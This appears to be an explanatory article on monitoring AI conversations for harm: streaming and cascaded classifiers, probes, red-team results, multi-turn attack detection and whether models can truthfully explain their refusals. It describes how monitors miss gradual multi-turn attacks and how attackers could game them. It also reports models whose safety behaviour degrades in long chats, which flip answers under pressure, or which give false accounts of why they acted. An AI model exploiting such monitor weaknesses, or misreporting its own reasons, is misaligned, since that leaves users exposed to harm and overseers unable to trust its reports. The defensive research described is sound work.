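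This method is laborious, but it produces labels that a person can inspect, whereas the softmax method relies on the probe to locate the harm without them. The team compared the classifier's flags with the first harmful sentence that people had marked in each of 813 replies. The first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of cases. The classifier did less well on replies that included models' written reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. It found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

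To avoid false alarms from single tokens, Qwen3Guard fires only when two tokens in a row look bad, which is much less smoothing than Anthropic's 16. The streaming version scores about two points lower than the version that waits for the complete reply on F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. That seems a small loss for being able to step in early, but the test sets were public benchmarks, and the team warns that targeted attacks could do more damage.

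After a flag, the system can have the model try again instead of ending the reply. In one experiment, the Qwen Team used a buffer of 40 tokens. When the classifier flagged a reply, the software rewound it and had the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe replies from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users would have had to wait for about 70 extra tokens on average.

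### One month of real traffic

Anthropic's final system combines the probe with a text classifier. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 with extra training reads the exchange and gives its own logit. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Whether a reply stops depends on both the probe's score and the classifier's. If the blocking threshold were zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would give 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, and the reply would continue. If the classifier gave −1 instead, the result would be 0.65, and the reply would stop.

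Combining the probe and the text classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On the stored attacks, their rankings agreed less than those of two text classifiers. The combination also missed fewer attacks than either one alone. The researchers chose the mixing weights for that comparison on the test data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

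From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *shadow deployment*, where it recorded scores without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. It used about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused or flagged |
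|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

There is little reason to doubt the impressive saving, since it comes from the design. The progress on false alarms is less clear. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But their own rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, and the final system flags a little more traffic than the two before it. They also don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. Because this harm is so rare, most of the flags were probably false.

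The single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours of work, is the lowest rate of the four systems. It didn't produce answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, so it wasn't a universal jailbreak. The counts of vulnerabilities are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the oldest system's rate, the expected number in that many attempts is about 3.7, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test before trying it on the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed attackers sample questions with their grading criteria, and changed the rewards.

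These results all come from the developer's own testing in one area of harm. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked versions of the system, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. It does report that bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

### A few words in a million tokens

Google DeepMind faced a different difficulty because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to tell from legitimate requests because a programmer fixing a security hole and an attacker exploiting it may ask similar questions. The probes judge only prompts, so the study doesn't show how well they would work halfway through a reply.

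The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then hid harmful requests before, after or in the middle of huge codebases. The table compares three probes with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attention probe averages over the tokens using learned weights, so some count more than others.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
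|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The first two probes missed nearly all the long attacks, because a short request barely changes an average over so many tokens. Taking the single highest token score instead causes false alarms, because any one of a million tokens can score high by chance. One probe of that kind missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The team selected a design that averages scores within 10-token windows and takes the highest average. Anthropic's 16-token window is based on a similar idea, which makes it more likely that short windows are useful across models.

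A simple Google probe that used a running average flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Google had trained that probe on averages over whole prompts. Anthropic trains its newer probe on short windows, so the result doesn't directly apply to it, but it shows that a live score can be wrong if training used a different kind of average.

Google's cascade also relies more on the probe. It passes prompts with very low probe scores, classifies those with very high scores as harmful, and sends only the uncertain ones in between, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. To reflect an operator's priorities, the weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

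The last two columns of the table show the worrying results. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes now used in Gemini, but that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The selected probe also missed more than a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns. This type of harm needs its own methods, which are covered in "How is harm found that no single message shows?"

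### Asking about the topic first

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes the first tier of its monitoring as a fast classifier that decides whether the content is related to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then judges whether the content is dangerous. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, is designed to detect attacks from the start.

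Topic is easier to judge than intent, so a filter that flags topics should rarely miss an openly dangerous biology question, though an attacker could get past it by hiding the subject in coded language. The filter also sends every pupil's question about proteins to the second tier, which makes that tier expensive to run. Whether it is better to filter by topic or by intent probably depends on the field. Relatively few chats are about biology, but a topic filter for programming would send a large share of all traffic to the second tier.

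OpenAI has since started to read activations as well. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers for cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, it improved how its safeguards handle context from other conversations.

### One token or a page of reasoning

The second stage of a cascade is usually a language model. The fastest way to get a verdict from it is to ask a yes-or-no question that it answers with a single token, "1" or "0". The score is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of both answers. A slower way is to let the model reason in writing and then give a score from 0 to 100. This could take hundreds of tokens, which is awkward while a user is waiting but acceptable for a small share of traffic or a later review.

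Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that Qwen3 models gave better results when they reasoned than when they answered with a single token. Combining several attempts improved the results further. The researchers also trained a small model only on one-token answers to whether a conversation involved cyber harm. Surprisingly, this training improved its performance when it reasoned, raising its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94. *AUROC* is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

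This result is useful to operators because one-token labels take little work to produce, unlike written reasoning. One-token training did about as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises reasoning and gets a reward for correct verdicts. One-token training followed by reinforcement learning gave the strongest model. Martin and Roger hadn't tuned their reinforcement learning much, so they don't claim that one-token training can replace it.

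AUROC is an imperfect guide to live monitoring because it covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all users. For strong classifiers, the researchers therefore also used a version limited to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Even 0.1% is twice the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system flags.

Training the model on cyber harm also made it better at judging whether AI agents had taken dangerous actions that nobody asked for. The gain was 75% as large as the gain from training on agent transcripts directly. Of the subjects tested, cyber harm was the closest to agent misbehaviour and helped the most. Examples from the neighbouring subject still improved results when they outnumbered the agent transcripts by 14 to 1. A company with only a few real cases of misbehaving agents could therefore make good use of its much larger collection of misuse cases.

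A different approach is to give a model written rules and let it reason from them. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models interpret a developer's policy directly instead of inferring it from labelled examples, which suits new risks for which few examples exist. However, they need a lot of computation and may not always do better than trained classifiers.

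Extra training can make a classifier worse at following written rules. Martin and Roger found two such failures. In the first, which they call *overflowing*, a model trained to find cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, although the prompt covered only cyberattacks. In the second, *sticking*, a model kept answering "yes" to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, even after the researchers changed the question to whether the user was French. It had answered that question correctly before the extra training. An operator who edits such a classifier's prompt might believe it enforces the new rule when it still enforces the old one.

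Training on general instructions after the classification training largely fixed both problems with little loss of accuracy. Each classification example contributes a single token, so when the researchers mixed 3,000 of them with 200,000 ordinary examples containing about 800 million tokens, their effect was lost. Training on the classification examples first preserved most of the benefit.

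## How is harm found that no single message shows?

Some harmful conversations, such as the invented chat about the former girlfriend, contain no harmful passage. Google's probe, which looks for short suspicious stretches of text, often missed attacks that built up over several turns.

### A harmful session made of acceptable turns

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this problem *conversational risk accumulation*. They define it for a *session*, one conversation from its first turn to its last. One classifier, g, scores each turn by itself. Another, G, scores each turn together with everything before it. A session is a case of accumulated risk if it meets three conditions:

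- The session as a whole is harmful.
- Every turn scores below the turn threshold τ when g reads it alone: max g(t_i) < τ.
- At least one turn reaches the session threshold θ when G also reads the history: max G(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1)) ≥ θ.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8 and the invented chat gets these scores:

| Turn | What the man asks for | Score of the turn alone | Score with the history |
|---|---|---|---|
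| 1 | A polite letter about a debt | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | A firmer letter, since she has moved and blocked him | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | How people locate photographs | 0.04 | 0.85 |

The highest score for a single turn is 0.30, so a monitor that reads each turn separately raises no flag. When the monitor also reads the conversation history, the third turn scores 0.85. Adding up the separate scores would not help much, because they total only 0.39 here, while forty harmless turns at 0.02 each total 0.80.

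The definition depends on the classifiers as well as the conversation. If a better turn-level classifier gave the second turn 0.82, the session would no longer qualify, although the man would be just as dangerous. A classifier could also meet the third condition by giving every conversation a score of 1, so the important measure in practice is how many harmless sessions cross the same threshold.

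Mishra and colleagues list several ways risk can accumulate over a conversation. A user may split a forbidden procedure into small questions, wear down the model's refusals, collect harmless facts that together identify a person, gradually shift the goal of the conversation, or plant misleading instructions early on. Some cases involve no bad intent. A pupil who asks for a hint, then a bigger hint, then the next step may end up with the whole homework assignment done for them.

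### Drift, disclosure and refusals

Mishra and colleagues tried to detect such sessions with three signals that software can update after every turn.

The first is *drift* from the opening topic. Software converts the user's opening purpose and a summary of the current conversation into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then calculates

drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

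The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The software halves it to get a number from 0 to 1.

The information signal tracks what the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. For a person, the list of possible facts might be name, role, employer, location, schedule and contact details. Each fact has a weight: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The signal is

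information = (sum of w_k × a_k²) ÷ (sum of the highest possible w_k),

where w_k is the total weight of the facts disclosed about entity k, and a_k is the share of the listed facts that the model has disclosed. Squaring that share makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than scattered facts.

Suppose name and role are public, employer is internal, location is confidential, and schedule and contact details are restricted. The weights add up to 1.10. Once the model has given someone's name, role and employer, the signal is 0.20 × 0.5² ÷ 1.10, or about 0.05. If it then adds the location and schedule, the signal rises about tenfold, to 0.75 × (5/6)² ÷ 1.10, or about 0.47.

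The refusal signal measures whether the model is refusing less often. The software marks each recent reply 1 if it contains a refusal or hedge and 0 if it doesn't, fits a straight line through the marks, and reverses the sign of the slope. For the marks 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the line falls by 0.2 per turn, so the signal is +0.2. An S-shaped function converts the signal to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a flat trend. The default window covers six turns, so the signal reacts slowly.

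The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum, with default weights chosen by hand:

session score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information + 0.20 × refusal trend.

In the invented chat, even if locating photographs counted as unrelated to the debate, drift would add only 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. The information signal would be zero, because the software reads the model's replies and the man supplied the facts about the woman. The model hasn't refused anything yet, so the refusal trend is flat and adds 0.10. The total would be 0.275, below the default warning level of 0.45, so the man would get no warning.

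The weighted sum also did badly on the team's own benchmark of 1,200 artificial conversations, each with eight user turns. Half are harmful and half are harmless "twins" on matching topics. On the 240 conversations set aside for testing, its AUROC was 0.598, barely better than guessing. At a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it would also flag 67% of the harmless ones.

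The average combines very different results for different types of harm. AUROC was 0.985 for splitting a procedure into parts and 1.000 for wearing down refusals, but only 0.159 for collecting facts about a person. For that last type, the harmless conversation scored higher than the harmful one in about 84% of pairs. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the information signal. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the software recognised more names and places in them than in the harmful conversations, which were about fictional people.

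Their results point at least as much to drift. Removing the information signal lowered the AUROC for this group from 0.159 to 0.000, while removing the drift signal raised it to 0.678. A harmless chat about a scientist's life may cover more topics than a patient attempt to find out where someone lives, and the drift signal doesn't distinguish between a change of subject and a change of purpose.

Better weights helped only partly. On a later version of the benchmark with five types of harm, the best combination scored 0.784, with 95% of the weight on the refusal trend. That signal relies on a list of keywords, and its results on 200 snippets matched those of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, only 11.5% of the time.

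### 972 conversations from outside the benchmark

Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the signals. At each turn it takes eight numbers as input, including the three signals, the length of the reply, the position of the turn and the score from an ordinary turn-level filter. It carries information forward from earlier turns, so it can learn, for example, that drift matters more when disclosures are also increasing. Later turns count more in training because the accumulated risk should be clearer by then.

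The team trained CRA-Net only on artificial conversations, then tested it on 972 others, all with three user turns. The 750 harmful ones came from CoSafe, a dataset of gradual attacks that the team describes as human-written. The 222 harmless ones came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats.

| Method | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The three signals | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3, smallest version | The whole conversation | 0.695 |
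| CRA-Net | Eight numbers per turn | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | The whole conversation | 0.997 |

Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of classifiers, was not trained on the team's benchmark but still ranked the conversations almost perfectly. This suggests that an operator should try giving a good text classifier the whole conversation before building special signals. Access to the whole conversation isn't sufficient, though, because Llama Guard 3 also had it and still showed a weakness. A test on artificial conversations alone would have missed that weakness, since Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on the artificial benchmark.

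Despite scoring 0.919, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats at the threshold the team had set on artificial conversations. It ranked most attacks above most harmless chats, but gave most attacks scores too low to trigger a flag. In a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, those rates would mean about 21 correct flags and 18,000 false ones. The 1.8% is itself uncertain, because it represents only four of the 222 harmless chats.

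The harmful and harmless conversations also came from different collections, so a classifier could do well by recognising the style or subjects of CoSafe rather than harm. A harder test would include harmless conversations on the same sensitive subjects, such as one in which a tenant is trying to trace a landlord who has kept a deposit.

The results also call for caution because the team consists of two independent researchers and one university academic, and some of its figures conflict. In one setting, a CRA-Net variant's false-positive rate on ordinary chats is zero in the text but 60% in a table. In another table, Qwen3Guard flags every harmless chat at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks. If it had to flag them all to catch that many attacks, its AUROC could not be above 0.95, so this figure and the reported AUROC of 0.997 can't both be right.

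Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net where an operator needs a fast score after every turn and a record of which signals rose. They don't claim that it is more accurate than Qwen3Guard. Its speed advantage is smaller than the network's time of 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session suggests, because calculating the signals takes another 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 read the whole conversation in 84 milliseconds. The record is more useful than the speed, because it lets a reviewer see that the model disclosed a location at turn five without having to trust anyone's explanation of the score.

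### When counting turns gives a perfect score

Mishra and colleagues built their own benchmark partly because of a flaw in a public set of 1,800 CoSafe conversations. All 750 conversations in which an attack builds up have three user turns, while the 1,050 in the comparison group have only one, so a program that only counts turns gets a perfect AUROC of 1.0.

This is a *confound*, a difference between two groups that lets a test succeed for the wrong reason. The weighted sum of signals had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this set, but it fell to 0.083 when the team compared the same attacks with ordinary chats that also had three user turns. In one check, a threshold set on the original data flagged all 120 ordinary multi-turn chats.

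Many of the one-turn conversations in the comparison group are direct attacks, so the group can't be used to measure the false-positive rate for harmless users. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that read the text, scored only 0.659 on this set. A model looking for harm would find it in both groups, so the low score doesn't mean GPT-4o-mini is a worse monitor than the turn counter.

In this dataset, a classifier that uses conversation length detects only how the data was assembled. Length may still be useful evidence in real traffic if harmful conversations do last longer there.

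Giving every conversation the same length removes only this shortcut. CRA-Net relied partly on recognising particular sentences. It scored 0.993 on the first version of the team's benchmark, which repeated a small stock of phrases, but only 0.829 after a language model reworded those phrases. A variant of CRA-Net, which was penalised during training if its internal state revealed the type of attack it was reading, scored 0.919 both before and after the rewording.

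Neither version reliably detected unfamiliar kinds of attack. When the team trained CRA-Net on two types of harm and tested it on the third, it scored 1.000 on worn-down refusals, 0.447 on procedures split into parts and 0.000 on collected facts. Training on four types and testing on a fifth raised the average to 0.628. An operator using such a monitor would have to assume it might miss a new tactic altogether.

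### Weighing two interpretations

A different approach is to have the chatbot itself examine the conversation before each reply. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small Llama model to do this in four steps:

1. It lists signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, such as gradual escalation or pressure after a refusal.
2. It writes an innocent and a hostile interpretation of what the user wants, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
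3. It rates the overall risk from 1 to 5.
4. It answers fully, answers within limits or declines, depending on that rating.

The two interpretations are meant to stop the model from settling too early on a refusal or an answer. In the invented chat, the innocent interpretation would be a man with an unpaid loan and a hobby. After the second turn, the hostile one would become more plausible.

Miah and colleagues tested the model against seven automated attack methods that can spread a request over several turns or attempts. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time against the original Llama model, 31.4% against the best competing defence and 14.5% against the trained model. The two methods not used in training succeeded about 20% of the time.

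In attack conversations, the model noted signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns, rising to 85% by the seventh turn, so a monitor that judged only first turns would have found almost nothing. In harmless conversations, the rate stayed near zero. Some of the rise may be a selection effect, because attacks that succeed early may never reach a seventh turn. Even so, it fits the idea that the evidence is in the sequence of messages.

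The trained model also answered 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, about the same as the original model, while the best competing defence answered 53.1%. But these were single prompts, so they don't show how the model would treat a novelist or a nurse who had discussed poisons for twenty turns. A system that looks for gradual escalation seems most likely to make mistakes in conversations like these.

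The extra reasoning took 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 in attacks. It is also exposed to the user's text, so Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the reasoning's format could try to manipulate it.

### Probes trained on single messages

Probes would take less compute to follow a conversation, but a probe that works on single messages may not work later in a conversation. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this with probes that detect missing information rather than harm.

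The researchers first trained probes to recognise questions that the model couldn't answer, such as a maths problem with a missing quantity. On single questions like those in their training data, the probes reached AUROCs of about 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers then generated 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, and used the probes to predict at each turn whether the model still lacked something it needed.

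In three of the four models in this test, the AUROC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best on single questions. At 0.20, a probe ranks four out of five pairs the wrong way round. Some very early layers scored 0.77 to 0.85, though partly because of surface wording. In 74 to 98% of conversations, the probe indicated too early, usually by one or two turns, that the user had supplied enough information.

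When Kamiński and colleagues trained new probes on the conversations, the AUROC rose to about 0.93. The activations therefore contained the information, but in a different pattern from the one the old probes had learned. Part of the difference came from the model's own replies. Removing them from the context raised the old probe's score in one model from 0.789 to 0.829.

The recovery to 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because a simple classifier that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91. A turn's relative position in the conversation gave 0.934 by itself, because users in this dataset supply the missing facts as the conversation goes on. When the researchers compared only turns with the same turn number, the probe averaged about 0.80 and the word-based classifier 0.79. Conversation length can therefore distort a test of probes, much as it distorted the test on CoSafe.

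These results show that a probe's high score on single messages is poor evidence of how well it will work on later turns. They don't show that safety probes fail in conversations, because the experiments tested for missing information rather than harm, and used artificial conversations and models with only 8 to 12 billion parameters. Anthropic's probe also learned from whole exchanges rather than isolated questions. A company that wants to use a probe throughout a conversation should train and test it on conversations, compare turns at the same position, and check whether a simple word-based classifier would do as well.

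### The model's behaviour also changes

Even a monitor that judged every user correctly would have to deal with changes in the model's behaviour during the conversation. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this with 5,111 maths questions, about half of them unanswerable. After each answer, they either asked the model whether it was sure or suggested a different number.

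GPT-4o's first answers to the solvable questions were right 97% of the time and a DeepSeek model's 95%, which gave little indication of how differently the two would respond to a follow-up. When the researchers then asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers, but the DeepSeek model kept only 56.6%. GPT-4o's tendency to keep its answers was also a drawback, because it kept more than 70% of its wrong ones.

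These models were changing their answers to maths questions rather than abandoning safety rules, but the study shows why testing only first replies can miss large differences between models. It also shows that one follow-up question can change an answer.

Long conversations can change a model's style and conduct. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out similar but moved towards a style typical of that model. When different models debated, some shifted their partners' style towards their own much more than others did. No people took part, so the study can't show how far a human user would steer a model. Ko and Geiping also cite Lu and colleagues, who found that models drift from their usual assistant character in long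 conversations, particularly with vulnerable users.

In August 2025, after Adam Raine's parents had sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", as quoted in the press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might, for example, correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first expresses intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. A user in distress may write for hours, so the safeguards could weaken when that person most needs them.

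OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported that, by its own measure, the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. But this overall reduction doesn't show how the model behaves after a hundred messages.

In May 2026, OpenAI made changes to address risk that emerges over time, including "safety summaries", which are written notes on safety-relevant context. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for both relevance and factual accuracy.

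A summary lets a model take earlier warning signs into account without rereading everything, but a mistake in it could affect every later reply. If a summary of the invented chat recorded "user is trying to recover a debt" and left out the blocked number, the question about photographs would look harmless again. An average of 4.34 does not rule out such omissions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* extends the search for patterns to separate conversations, where a wrong or missing detail could carry over from one of a user's chats to the next.

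Longer tasks can also expose problems that a company didn't know to test for. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

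## Can a model say why it answered as it did?

In the invented chat, the model refuses to locate the balcony. Its explanation might be that the man had mentioned a blocked number. A reviewer has good reason to check whether that remark caused the refusal. If it did, the safeguard responded to the danger. But if the model refuses all pictures of private homes, it could still help the next stalker who sends a picture of a street corner.

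Psychologists were checking people's explanations of themselves long before chatbots existed, and their dispute shows what a fair test needs.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people cannot reliably explain their own behavior in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether position had played a part, nearly all said no.

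Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by using general ideas about what causes such choices. A shopper might cite the fabric because it is a sensible reason to prefer one pair of stockings to another. An onlooker could have guessed the same reason, as with the model and the blocked number. A sincere, plausible story made up after the fact is often called a *confabulation*.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that this view was nearly impossible to refute, because wrong reports counted as evidence for it and correct ones counted as good guesses. They also thought some of the experiments were unfair. The effect of an item's position on shoppers' choices shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, and each shopper knew only about their own choice. They wanted to ask when, rather than whether, people can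 report accurately.

Later work suggests this was the better question. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that compared how much people said they cared about each feature of an option with how much that feature affected their choices. The highest correlation was about 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

### What would count as introspection

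Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for saying that a model introspects.

One condition is *privileged access*, which means that the report must depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to judge from your face or from what you say. The paper also gives an example that fails this condition. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues then showed that the model's answer followed the style of the text it had written, which anyone can read, whatever the actual setting was.

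The other condition is *second-order computation*. The model's report must rest on a representation of its internal state, such as "my answer was a guess", and not only on the state itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Its output might be right every time and would depend on the model's internal state, but the rule would not be monitoring in their sense.

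For a reviewer, a model's privileged access to its internal states matters more than whether it has a concept of them, because detecting a disturbance can be useful even without that concept. But a model that can detect one kind of internal disturbance may be no better at explaining its refusals than a model that can't.

### Predicting an answer, reporting a preference

Binder and colleagues tested privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of that behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information missing from the records.

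The model could have done this without knowing anything about its reasons. If asked whether its reply to a question would begin with a vowel, a model could work out the reply internally and answer from its first letter. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call self-simulation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a negative result. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

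Plunkett and colleagues came closer to the reviewer's question. They asked models how much weight they gave to different considerations when making a choice. To rule out plausible guesses, they first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess:

1. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area.
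2. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100. A character might therefore prefer small flats with low ceilings.
3. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, on 50 choices per character. The training data never stated the weights.
4. They estimated the weights the models had actually learned from thousands of new choices.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights, so the models couldn't look back at their own choices.

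A character's choice follows from a simple sum:

score of an option = sum of (weight × value of the attribute).

Suppose Macbeth gives daylight a weight of +80 and floor area a weight of −40, and both are measured from 0 to 1. A flat with daylight 0.9 and area 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52. A second flat with daylight 0.4 and area 0.2 scores 32 − 8 = 24, so he chooses the first.

The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations for the original models, without this training, were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. A reviewer who relied on them would often be wrong about how much a particular attribute mattered.

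Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples. It also raised the correlations for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. This gain is harder to interpret, because common sense may guide both a model's ordinary preferences and its description of them.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. Training on the choices might have stored a description of each character as well as the habit of choosing that way, and the model could then recall the description. Singh and colleagues add that an outsider who can sample many choices can also estimate the weights, which is how the experimenters knew them. The models had privileged access only compared with someone who sees a single conversation, but reviewers often see only one.

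In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, using copies saved during training. An early copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already chose well. Its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Some smaller models chose well but gave reports that were worse than random. Sensible behaviour is therefore no evidence that a model can describe what drives that behaviour.

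Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between models with accurate and inaccurate reports. They scored how much each trained part of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. This is consistent with accurate reports drawing on the same stored preferences as the choices. The test covered only 32 pairs of specially trained models, so the method is far from ready for checking explanations in live chats.

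### A word planted in the activations

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called *concept injection*. To get a pattern for the word "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its processing, added the bread pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

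At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted word in about 20% of trials. To count as a success, a model had to report the injection before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. To check for a general bias toward yes, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions where the normal answer was no, and the injected patterns didn't make the model say yes more often.

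In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" injected, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern had changed the text, but the model reported no injected thought. Successful replies also contained details that nobody could verify, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey treats only the detection and the name of the concept as confirmed.

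Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a reviewer wants to know. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant the word and gave a reason. A log would show the same conversation up to that answer in both cases, so the answer depended on something the log doesn't contain. But the model's claim that it meant the word was false, because it had never chosen it.

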